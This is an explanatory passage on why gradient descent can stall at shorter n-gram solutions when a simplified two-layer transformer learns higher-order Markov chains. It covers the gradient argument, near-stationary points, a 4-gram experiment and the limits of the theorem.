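∂L/∂θ = E[Σ_a (p_model(a) − p_true(a)) · ∂ log p_model(a)/∂θ]

Suppose the true chain has order 2 and the model has learned the correct bigram probabilities. For a given last token, the model's error depends on the token before it, but averages to zero over that earlier token. If the second factor in the formula depends only on the last token, the whole expression also averages to zero. The weights then stop changing, although a trigram rule would give a lower loss.

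The second factor meets this condition when the first layer attends only to the positions that the simpler rule needs, and a small change in the weights does not make it attend to any others. In practice, attention weights are never exactly zero, and a finite sequence gives only approximate counts. Varre and colleagues therefore call the shorter n-gram solutions near-stationary, meaning that the gradient vanishes in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. In their 4-gram experiment, the test loss levelled off close to the losses of the shorter n-gram predictors.

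The theorem shows that near-stationary points exist for a simplified two-layer transformer, but it doesn't prove that training reaches them or predict how long it stays there. It also covers predictors that skip positions, such as one that uses the tokens one and three positions back but not the token two back. Near-stationary points therefore exist for distant positions as well as nearby ones, and the theorem alone doesn't determine which of them training visits first.
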